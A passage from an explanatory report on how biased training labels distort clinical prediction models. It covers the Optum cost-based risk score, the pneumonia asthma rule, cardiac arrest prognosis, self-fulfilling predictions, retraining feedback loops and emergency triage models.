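A different experiment better shows what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. They again left out race, and the models differed only in their labels. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

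The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

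Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected, from 14.1%. The commercial score's 17.7% is not the right baseline for this comparison because its developer had trained it on national data.

The three models perform similarly by ordinary measures. For example, the patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those selected by the total-cost model. A developer could defend any of the three labels and would have little reason to suspect that the choice mattered so much to Black patients.

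The chronic-conditions label is probably biased too. The UK Biobank results showed that doctors leave many conditions unrecorded. If Black patients at this hospital had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, even 26.7% would be too low.

### Two priorities in one label

Using total cost to measure need favours people who already get care. Of two equally sick patients, the one with regular specialist appointments and planned operations has higher bills, and so is more likely to get a nurse and extra appointments than the one who has been going without.

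The label also serves a payer's interest in avoiding expense. Someone with badly controlled diabetes who rarely sees a doctor may cost an insurer almost nothing this year. Helping that person would save little within a one-year budget, and the programme would add to the bill, since Obermeyer and colleagues found that it raised spending on primary care and help at home. A score trained on next year's cost ranks such a patient low. *Introducing the Team Card*, a paper on the governance of medical AI, traces the bias to the choice between reducing costs and increasing access to care as the problem to solve.

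The retraining results make it possible to partly separate these priorities. Avoidable cost is still a financial target, and arguably a better one for a payer, because a care programme can prevent an emergency admission but not a planned operation. The model trained on avoidable cost found 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model. It also raised the proportion of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than half of the total rise to 26.7%.

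Much of the bias therefore brought the payer no benefit. It came from counting all spending, including routine and planned care that some patients can get more easily than others. Selecting patients by chronic conditions instead of avoidable cost involves a trade-off, because the selected patients then account for less of the avoidable cost but more of the illness.

### The developer's response

The paper didn't name the product, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a UnitedHealth Group company. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. A news story archived in the AI Incident Database quotes their objection that relying on past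 spending appeared to "inherently prioritize white patients who have had greater access to healthcare".

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, and nobody had disputed it. Optum also called the researchers' conclusions misleading and, according to Healthcare Finance News, said the same of the hospital's use of the model. Yet an undated Optum product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, advertises the software as a way to find the "individuals who will benefit most" from health management programmes, which is very close to what the hospital used it for.

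Optum's better argument was that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The 2019 study had data on this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on things doctors didn't control, such as which clinic a patient attended, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of doctors' judgment. Still, they give little reason to think doctors were correcting the score.

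The developer had been more cooperative in private. Before the paper came out, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

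This suggests that a developer can fix most of a problem like this without new statistical methods and without giving up cost entirely. The 84% refers to the excess of illness at equal scores, so it can't be compared directly with the selection percentages above. According to the paper, the two sides hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the product. Autor still described this only as a goal when retelling the story in December 2025.

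### Cost as a target for budgets

Cost is the right thing to predict for some purposes, such as setting payments to insurers. Medicare pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member. If the sum were the same for everyone, insurers would make money by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Medicare therefore pays more for members whose age and diagnoses predict higher spending, a practice called risk adjustment. Public programmes for people on low incomes do something similar. In June, the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) published a practice note on risk adjustment for Medicaid. Medicaid and a related programme for children together covered more than 76.8 million people in October 2025.

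Even in budgeting, a forecast from past spending carries forward past differences in access. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, approximated Medicare's payment formula using records of 4.4 million people. For Black members, the formula predicted $691 a year more than their care cost. But the paper also estimated that payments would have to rise by a further $518 a year to cover what these members would have spent if they had used care as White members with similar characteristics did.

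If budgets always follow past use, there may never be money to provide more care, even though an insurer might reasonably say it can't budget for care that people don't use. Whether Medicare should pay the extra is a policy choice, and Reitsma and colleagues say officials should set such targets only after wide consultation.

A cost forecast is much harder to defend when a hospital also uses it to decide who gets help. If two patients are each forecast to cost $5,000 but one is far sicker, the forecast may be perfectly good for a budget, but it is unfair to use it to allocate a nurse's time.

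### One hospital and one product

The detailed findings come from one hospital and one product, and the data are more than ten years old. They compare only Black and White patients, all of whom had insurance and a primary-care doctor, so they don't show how such a score would work for people with less access to care. The study also didn't measure how many patients became sicker because their scores kept them out of the programme, which would depend on how much the programme helps.

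The developer's replication is the best evidence that the result was not specific to the hospital, although it covered the same product. Obermeyer and colleagues write in their playbook that they have since replicated the study in other settings with other partners. Other researchers can't easily check the original records, which are confidential. The 2019 team released an artificial data set that imitates those records, but reanalysing it doesn't test whether the result holds at another hospital.

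Any accurate cost forecast used to measure medical need will underrate the illness of a group that gets less care for the same conditions. The size of the error depends on the local shortfall in spending, so an estimate from one hospital may not apply to another. A hospital can find the size of its own error only by plotting its scores against its patients' health.

### Cost-based scores in 2025 and 2026

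"This is not a problem with one algorithm, or one company," Obermeyer said in 2019, in another report archived in the AI Incident Database. Little public evidence shows how many health systems still choose patients mainly by predicted cost. The available evidence suggests that some have changed their labels, but the financial reasons for using cost remain.

Crowley, Harner and colleagues (2025) argue in the subtitle of *New healthcare payment models* that "risk scores aren't enough to guide resource allocation". They note that economic pressure is pushing payers towards fixed budgets based on actuarial risk. Hospitals paid this way need cost forecasts for their accounts, and it is convenient to use the same forecasts to choose patients.

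Some insurers also still direct help towards people who use a lot of care. *Perspectives on Health-Related Social Needs for Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries* (2026) looked at how private Medicare plans find members with social needs that affect their health. The plans' methods varied and included case management aimed at "high utilizers". Even without machine learning, a rule like this can miss people who are sick but get little care.

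Other organisations have added different labels or replaced cost. After the 2019 study, Arcadia, a competitor of Optum, pointed out that its own score combines predicted total expense with predictions of avoidable emergency visits and unplanned admissions. Cost is still one of the three parts. In Maryland, the Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026) documents models for the state's primary-care programme, including one that predicts avoidable hospital admissions instead of spending. Avoidable admissions are closer than spending to what a care programme can prevent, but a patient who should have gone to hospital and never did is still recorded as having no admission.

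## How do past treatments distort the risks a model learns?

Death is in some ways a better label than cost or a diagnosis, because hospitals usually know whether a patient died, even if no doctor suspected the disease. But a model trained on deaths learns how dangerous a condition was for people who got the usual care, and the danger without that care can be very different.

### The asthma rule

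In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which would save money. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why the project's best models were never used in patient care.

Those models were neural networks, and on one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produces readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

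The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying described the data correctly, but it is backwards as medical advice. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that was keeping them alive.

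Let T be 1 if a patient gets intensive care and 0 if not. Y₁ is 1 if the patient would die with that care, and Y₀ is 1 if they would die without it. If doctors choose the treatment using only the recorded facts *x*, the death rate in the records is

P(death | x) = P(T = 1 | x) × P(Y₁ = 1 | x) + P(T = 0 | x) × P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

A model trained on past records estimates P(Y = 1 | x), the risk of death given the care that patients usually received. To decide who can safely stay at home, a doctor needs P(Y₀ = 1 | x), the risk if they are treated at home. In an invented example, 25% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, 6% would die if treated in intensive care, and doctors send 95% of them to intensive care. Their recorded death rate is 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 7%. In the data that Caruana and colleagues used, about 11% of all pneumonia patients died, so a model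 would rank patients with asthma as safer than average.

The project team knew they could fix the asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or training the neural networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because a network that had learned this pattern had probably learned others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also survive pneumonia more often because doctors treat them aggressively. The team chose a logistic regression model instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

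Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covers 14,199 patients. Their model adds up a separate risk curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy compared with them.

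The model again gave asthma patients a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get more care and get it sooner, but they did not confirm this.

People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors know. If intensive care had only brought these patients' death rate down to the average, the model would have given asthma no weight, and probably nobody would have questioned that. A readable model makes this kind of distortion easier to find, but only when the result looks odd to someone with medical knowledge.

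### Deaths after doctors stop treatment

When doctors withhold or stop treatment, the records make a condition look more dangerous than it would be with treatment. This is a particular problem in research on cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Many resuscitated patients stay in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Doctors use brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity and other tests to judge whether these patients will recover. If the outlook is poor, they may agree with the family to withdraw life support. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, such withdrawals are the most common cause of death among patients in hospital care after resuscitation.

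*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* illustrates the problem with the case of Hans, a 62-year-old whose tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family decide to stop treatment, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because his death appears to confirm it.

A model trained on such records would underestimate these patients' chance of recovering with continued treatment. Suppose that 5% of patients with a certain scan result would recover if treatment continued, but doctors withdraw it from 90% of patients with that result (these numbers are also invented). Only 0.5% of the patients in the records will have recovered, so the model will predict a 99.5% chance of death or lasting coma. Doctors who trust that prediction may then stop treating the remaining 10% as well.

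Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many recorded deaths might have been avoided. They studied 2,391 patients treated at one centre between 2010 and 2022 who were unresponsive after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. They included the last two causes because doctors may have held back some treatments from those patients too. Three or four specialists from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

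| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one specialist gave this estimate | All specialists gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of deaths | 15.9% of deaths |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The study's headline figure of 63.8% sounds more alarming than it is. A death counted if just one specialist gave the patient as little as a 1% chance of recovery, and the median estimate was below 1%. Most of these patients would probably have died or stayed unconscious anyway. Still, the specialists knew each patient had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Those who worked at the treating hospital also gave lower estimates than outsiders did.

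The timing of withdrawals is another reason for doubt. When doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook, half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest. A quarter of the patients who woke up took more than 91 hours to do so. The two groups differed in many ways, so this doesn't mean a quarter of the patients who died would have woken.

Some evidence suggests that careful doctors make few such mistakes. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings* reports on doctors who usually waited at least seven days before a decision and combined several kinds of test. They continued life support for some patients despite poor results, followed them over the long term, and saw no unexpected recoveries. But doctors sometimes stop treatment when the tests are unclear. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic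 Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was uncertain. The labels are probably most misleading for these patients, for whom a doctor would most want a model's help.

Researchers can't solve the problem by dropping everyone whose treatment stopped. Doctors chose whose treatment to stop based on test results, so the remaining patients are not typical, and a hospital can't know in advance which new patients will resemble them. Some studies use data from places where law, religion or custom rules out withdrawing life support. This helps, but Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors there may still treat a patient less intensively if they expect a poor outcome.

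### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A hospital that acts on a pessimistic prediction can make it come true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this harms patients without lowering the model's measured performance.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Its researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they get low scores and no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,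 so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

Some invented survival rates show what happens to the model's accuracy if the two groups are the same size:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival with slow-growing tumours | Survival with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours (after) | 60% | 25% | 0.68 |

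Of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 15 more now die within six months. The AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are further apart, which makes the groups easier for the model to rank.

In the general version, Y₁ is 1 if a patient would survive with the treatment and Y₀ is 1 if they would survive without it. The hospital treats anyone whose score f(x) is above a threshold λ (lambda). Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital starts using it. They call it harmful to a group if that group's outcomes get worse. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the model harms the group with record *x* exactly when

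f(x) ≤ λ and P(Y₁ = 1 | x) > P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

The model harms a group when that group loses a treatment that was helping it. The model is also provably self-fulfilling whenever the treatment helps every group, even if it helps some more than others. So if a hospital used to give everyone a useful treatment and now withholds it from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients are harmed and the AUC does not fall. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on old records, so even an excellent test result before launch does not rule out this harm.

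The proof covers only a simple setting, with one yes-or-no input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The pneumonia case falls outside it, because doctors were already treating patients with asthma differently. In simulations with realistic treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues still found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. In small cell lung cancer, for example, doctors already use prognostic scores to avoid aggressive treatment of patients they don't expect to benefit.

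A helpful model can also look worse once doctors act on its predictions. If it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them preventive drugs, fewer of them will have one. The AUC then falls, and a hospital that watches only the AUC might drop a model that is saving lives.

Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 25% of those patients survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was well calibrated before launch stays so only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment makes no difference. Models that help patients therefore lose calibration as well as models that harm them. Whether patients do better or worse than predicted gives some indication of the model's effect, but other changes in the hospital may also have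 affected the results. The researchers prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

Retraining the model, the usual response to poor calibration, would make matters worse here. The new model would predict 25% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and be perfectly calibrated, and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment.

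### Doctors' actions as inputs

Past care also affects a model's inputs. The pneumonia data include a blood test for urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys are failing. The record has a 0 if staff didn't measure the level or assumed it was normal, and the readable model predicted a lower risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

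Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how common such patterns are. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test helped predict survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests in which they compared timing with results, the timing of the order was the better predictor.

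The odd-hour effect mentioned earlier was large for white blood cell counts. Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal result from a 4 a.m. test, but 91.4% for those with an abnormally high result from a 4 p.m. test. The time since the previous test made an even larger difference. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal result less than a day after their previous test, but 95.3% for those with an abnormally high result who hadn't been tested for at least a year. Doctors rarely repeat this test within a day unless they are worried.

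Tests at 4 a.m. are mostly for people who are already in hospital, but Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only part of the difference. Their models were deliberately simple, and each used one test along with age, sex and race. A model with hundreds of inputs might depend less on the timing of any single test, but it would also have many more such clues.

These clues work only while doctors keep behaving the same way. If a hospital began running blood counts on every patient at 4 a.m., healthy patients would start to look like the worrying cases in the old records.

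A model may also depend on a doctor's earlier diagnosis. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a general model on first-day charges and another only on heart attack patients. The second model predicted the outcomes of later heart attack patients better than the general model, despite having far fewer examples. They suggest that an order is easier to interpret once a doctor has identified the disease, because there is a standard treatment to compare it with. Such a model might therefore be much less accurate than published if a hospital used it before diagnosis.

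Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use this dependence by running one model on doctors' actions and another on the scans, then reviewing any patient for whom the two predictions differ. Some developers have also begun to measure the effect. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists tests ordered on suspicion as a source of bias and reports how much the pattern of measurements contributes to its model's predictions.

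### Retraining on records that a model has influenced

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's predictions influence decisions and affect what happens to patients. When those decisions become later training data, they create a feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several kinds. A model can change who appears in the data, so a score that decides who gets a test can make undertesting worse. It can also change the outcome. For example, if staff save a patient because a model predicted a high risk of death, the patient is recorded as a survivor.

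A model retrained on those records may learn that the warning signs were harmless. This repeats the asthma mistake, except that the model's own alerts now prompt the extra care.

In an invented example, a group of patients has a 40% risk of death, an alert cuts that risk to 15%, and the model sends an alert whenever the predicted risk is at least 20%. After a year of alerts, a model retrained on that year alone predicts 15% and sends none. The death rate returns to 40%, the next model sends alerts again, and the cycle repeats. Retraining on all the years together only delays the problem in this example, because the prediction still falls, to 27.5% and then 23%, and drops below the cut-off at the fifth retraining. Consistent with this delay, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models deteriorate, finds that retraining on the full history withstands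 feedback loops better than updating on recent data.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such loops with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly does not flag, so the retrained model wrongly flagged more survivors.

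One model can also spoil the data for another. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* simulated the use of a model for kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death, which lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When a simulated hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The paper explains that preventing one complication can also prevent a death that would have followed it, so the old link between a patient's condition and their risk of death no longer holds. These percentages depend on assumptions about how often doctors act on a prediction and how much that helps, so they are not forecasts for a particular hospital.

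Feedback loops are harder to notice when the model leads doctors to withhold treatment than when its alerts save patients. A patient saved by an alert makes the model's prediction wrong, and somebody may investigate. But if doctors stop treatment because the model predicted a low chance of survival, the patient dies as predicted, and retraining makes the model more confident.

Retraining can also improve a model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model on emergency records from 2018 to 2023. Retraining it every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Because the study replayed past records, the predictions could not have changed anyone's care and created a feedback loop. The result shows the benefit of keeping up with changes in patients and practice, which a hospital has to weigh against the risk of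 such a loop.

Recent evidence from working hospitals shows that models drift, but not how much of the drift they cause themselves. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Calibration got worse in all four, often before any visible change in how well they ranked patients. The decline was more closely linked to changes in the availability and timing of data than to changes in the patients. Kopanitsa left out systems the organisation had retrained, so the study can't show what retraining does.

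The study also measured how well the systems performed, not how patients fared. Some of the calibration could therefore have been lost because doctors acted on the predictions and prevented the outcomes. To find out, a hospital would need to know whose care the predictions had changed. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start recording this, since most proposed ways to correct a loop depend on it.

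## What do models learn from emergency triage records?

At triage, the first decision in most emergency visits, a nurse assesses the patient for a few minutes and assigns an urgency level. The level affects how long the patient waits, which part of the department they go to and who treats them. Developers use records of these visits to train models that recommend a level for new patients. If nurses have often undertriaged a group, giving its members lower urgency levels than their conditions warranted, a model could learn to do the same.

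### The Emergency Severity Index

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 70% of American emergency departments use this index, a set of written rules that dates from 1998. The nurse starts at the top level and stops at the first one that fits the patient.

| Level | What the nurse decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient needs life-saving treatment at once | Someone who has stopped breathing |
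| 2 | The patient is at high risk, newly confused or in severe distress, and shouldn't wait | Chest pain that suggests a heart attack |
| 3 | The patient can wait and will need two or more types of resource | Stomach pain that calls for blood tests and a scan |
| 4 | The patient will need one type of resource | A twisted ankle that calls for an X-ray |
| 5 | The patient will need no resources | A repeat prescription |

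If a level 3 patient has a worrying heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen level, the nurse considers level 2 instead. A "resource" is a type of test or treatment, so ten blood tests count as one, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Scans, intravenous fluids and injected medicines count, while tablets, splints and crutches don't.

The nurse's judgment of urgency therefore decides who gets level 1 or 2. Below that, a patient's level depends mainly on a forecast of what the hospital will do for them. In the records that Sax and colleagues studied, 82% of visits were at levels 3 to 5. The forecast helps a department send simple cases to a "fast track" for quick treatment, but it doesn't measure how ill anyone is. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues rate the index as having a high risk of label choice bias, because resource use at the same level of urgency varies with race and insurance.

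Suppose that patients from two groups arrive with the same stomach pain. Doctors order blood tests for all of them, but scan 70% of group A and only 40% of group B (these figures are invented). The most likely total is two resources for a patient in group A and one for a patient in group B, so an accurate forecast puts the group A patient at level 3 and the group B patient at level 4. This forecast has the same fault as the cost-based score, because both treat the care people get as a measure of the care they need. A level 4 rating may then help to confirm the forecast, because doctors are probably less likely to order a scan for a patient on the fast track.

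### How accurate are nurses' levels?

Sax and colleagues compared the triage levels nurses assigned with what happened later in the visit, using 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency doctors and three nurses first listed treatments and events that show a patient was critically ill, such as going on a ventilator. A computer program then checked each patient's level against the most serious event of the visit and the number of resources used. For example, it counted a level 3 patient who needed a ventilator as undertriaged, and a level 3 patient who used fewer than two resources as overtriaged.

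By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. They had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment. About two-thirds of the undertriage errors probably mattered less, such as assigning level 4 to a patient who had both an X-ray and a blood test.

Nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of White patients'. After adjusting for age, sex, neighbourhood, vital signs, other illnesses and hospital, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage. For comparison, patients who took insulin or a similar diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk than those who didn't.

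Black patients also had a 4.6% higher relative risk of overtriage, which might suggest that nurses rated them less accurately rather than always too low. But the program counted the resources patients got, not those they needed. If a Black patient at level 3 should have had a scan and nobody ordered one, the program could record the visit as overtriage. It could miss undertriage at levels 4 and 5 for the same reason. Sax and colleagues didn't study how patients fared afterwards, so their data can't show which explanation is right. The figures also predate the fifth version of the index, whose handbook has a new section on bias.

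### Triage and admission at a children's hospital

*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) examined 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston between 2019 and 2024. Doctors admitted 25.5% of White children, 12.5% of Black children and 12.2% of Hispanic children. For a fairer comparison, the researchers paired visits by Black or Hispanic children with visits by White children who had similar complaints, medical histories, insurance, neighbourhoods and other recorded characteristics. About half of Black children's visits and a third of Hispanic children's had a match.

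The table gives the odds of each outcome relative to matched White children, so a figure below 1 means the outcome was less common.

| Outcome | Black children | Hispanic children |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned level 2 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Assigned level 4 | 2.21 | 2.03 |
| Given intravenous medicine | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Admitted | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Admitted, among children at level 2 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Admitted, among children at level 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

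For example, if 25% of the White children were at level 2, an odds ratio of 0.70 would mean that about 19% of the matched Black children were. Intravenous medicines count as a resource, so a gap in their use can put a child at a less urgent level even when the nurse's forecast is accurate. Hispanic children also had fewer scans and X-rays, but there was no significant gap in the use of laboratory tests for either group.

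Doctors admitted Black children at level 2 less often than White children at the same level. If nurses had simply required Black children to be sicker before assigning them to level 2, doctors should have admitted those children more often. Either the doctors' decisions were also biased, or the White children were sicker in ways that the records don't show.

There is some evidence for both explanations. The gaps were widest among children with normal vital signs, whose cases leave doctors the most discretion. Among publicly insured children, the odds ratio for admission of Black children compared with White children was 0.68. Among privately insured children it was 0.96, and the difference between Black and White children was not significant. On the other hand, Black children who lived closest to the hospital had higher odds of admission than similar White children (1.40), while those who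 lived furthest away had lower odds (0.70). Families may travel a long way to a specialist hospital because their child has a complex illness, and the matching may not fully account for that.

Coggan and colleagues then trained a model to predict admission using only what was known at the start of a visit, including the triage level. It reached an AUC of 0.92 and relied most on the triage level, fever, time since arrival and distance from home. The researchers compared racial and ethnic groups using SHAP values, which split a prediction into the contribution of each input. A non-urgent level lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic children more than those of White children, while an urgent level raised White children's scores more than those of the other two groups.

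The model used the nurse's decision to predict the doctor's, so bias in either decision could affect its scores. Coggan and colleagues conclude that models trained on biased data will apply the bias to future patients. Their experiment shows that a model can learn a hospital's admission pattern, including its differences by race. The researchers had no separate measure of which children needed a bed, so they couldn't tell how much of that pattern was unjustified.

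The pattern of bias also differs between hospitals. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) covers 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent levels than White patients, yet doctors evaluated them more intensively for the same symptoms, which suggests that the nurses underestimated how much care they would get. *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine* (Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain, 2025) reports that the odds of undertriage were 1.7 times as high for Hispanic children as for Black children. The odds were also higher for children whose families preferred Spanish, whereas at Kaiser, patients whose main language wasn't English had a slightly lower risk. A correction that works for one hospital's records could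 therefore worsen the bias in another's.

### Four labels for a triage model

A developer can train a triage model on several different labels. Each of them can change even if the patient's illness stays the same.

| Label | What can change it when the illness is the same |
|---|---|
| The nurse's triage level | The nurse's judgment, and how many tests and treatments doctors at that hospital usually order |
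| Admission to hospital | Free beds, admission policy, insurance and whether the patient has help at home |
| Intensive care or death | The criteria for intensive care, the supply of those beds and how well treatment works |
| A condition on a list made by clinicians | Who wrote the list, and whether a doctor tested for the condition and recorded it |

Any model, including a language model, that perfectly copied the triage levels that Kaiser's nurses assigned would miss the same third of critically ill patients that the nurses missed. In practice, training on many visits averages out random mistakes but keeps consistent ones. The model would also learn local habits. Undertriage rates varied threefold among Kaiser's 21 departments, although they all used the same triage index.

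Admission is a convenient label because nearly every visit ends with a clear decision to admit the patient or not. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 visits to the Boston hospital where Chang and colleagues had studied testing rates. Doctors there admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. The researchers trained one neural network with race as an input and another without it. Adding race lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for White patients. The AUC rose only from 0.838 to 0.839.

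The shift means that doctors had admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than White patients with similar ages, complaints, vital signs and triage levels. The network that used race learned this difference. Leaving race out barely reduced accuracy, but the network without it could still inherit bias through the triage level, which was one of its inputs.

An admission label can also reflect a hospital's limited space. In the Boston children's study, crowding in the emergency department was among the 24 most important inputs to the admission model. Crowding doesn't make a child sicker, although it can be a sign of a winter outbreak.

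Intensive care is a better sign of severe illness, but hospitals have different rules for it. When the Mayo Clinic monitored lower-risk stroke patients outside intensive care, for instance, their label would have changed from 1 to 0 even though they were just as ill. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage* lists these differences between hospitals as a limitation of its models, which predict critical care and admission. Positive labels are also rare, since only 1.3% of visits at Kaiser led to intensive care. Adding deaths to the label includes some patients who never got an intensive-care bed, but deaths also depend on treatment, as the asthma rule showed.

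The clinicians' list comes closest to the purpose of triage, which is to find people who need immediate attention. But a condition counts only if someone finds it. If doctors miss more strokes in Black patients, as they did in Florida, the label will leave them out too. Including laboratory results and deaths helps, but only for patients whom doctors tested or whose deaths the hospital knows about.

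### TriageGO

TriageGO is a commercial triage tool that began at Johns Hopkins University. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) explains that the tool predicts three outcomes: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. If the risk of either of the first two is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. This replaces the nurse's forecast of the resources a patient will need with a forecast of admission, which also depends on the hospital's resources. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and makes the final decision.

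The inputs do not include race. Jeremiah Hinson, one of the developers, told Brooks (2024) in *Triage* that they left it out to avoid picking up biased patterns. He said his team had also checked the predictions at Johns Hopkins and found them equally accurate across groups. But as with the spending score, neither step would correct a biased label, for example if doctors had admitted Black patients less often than equally ill White patients.

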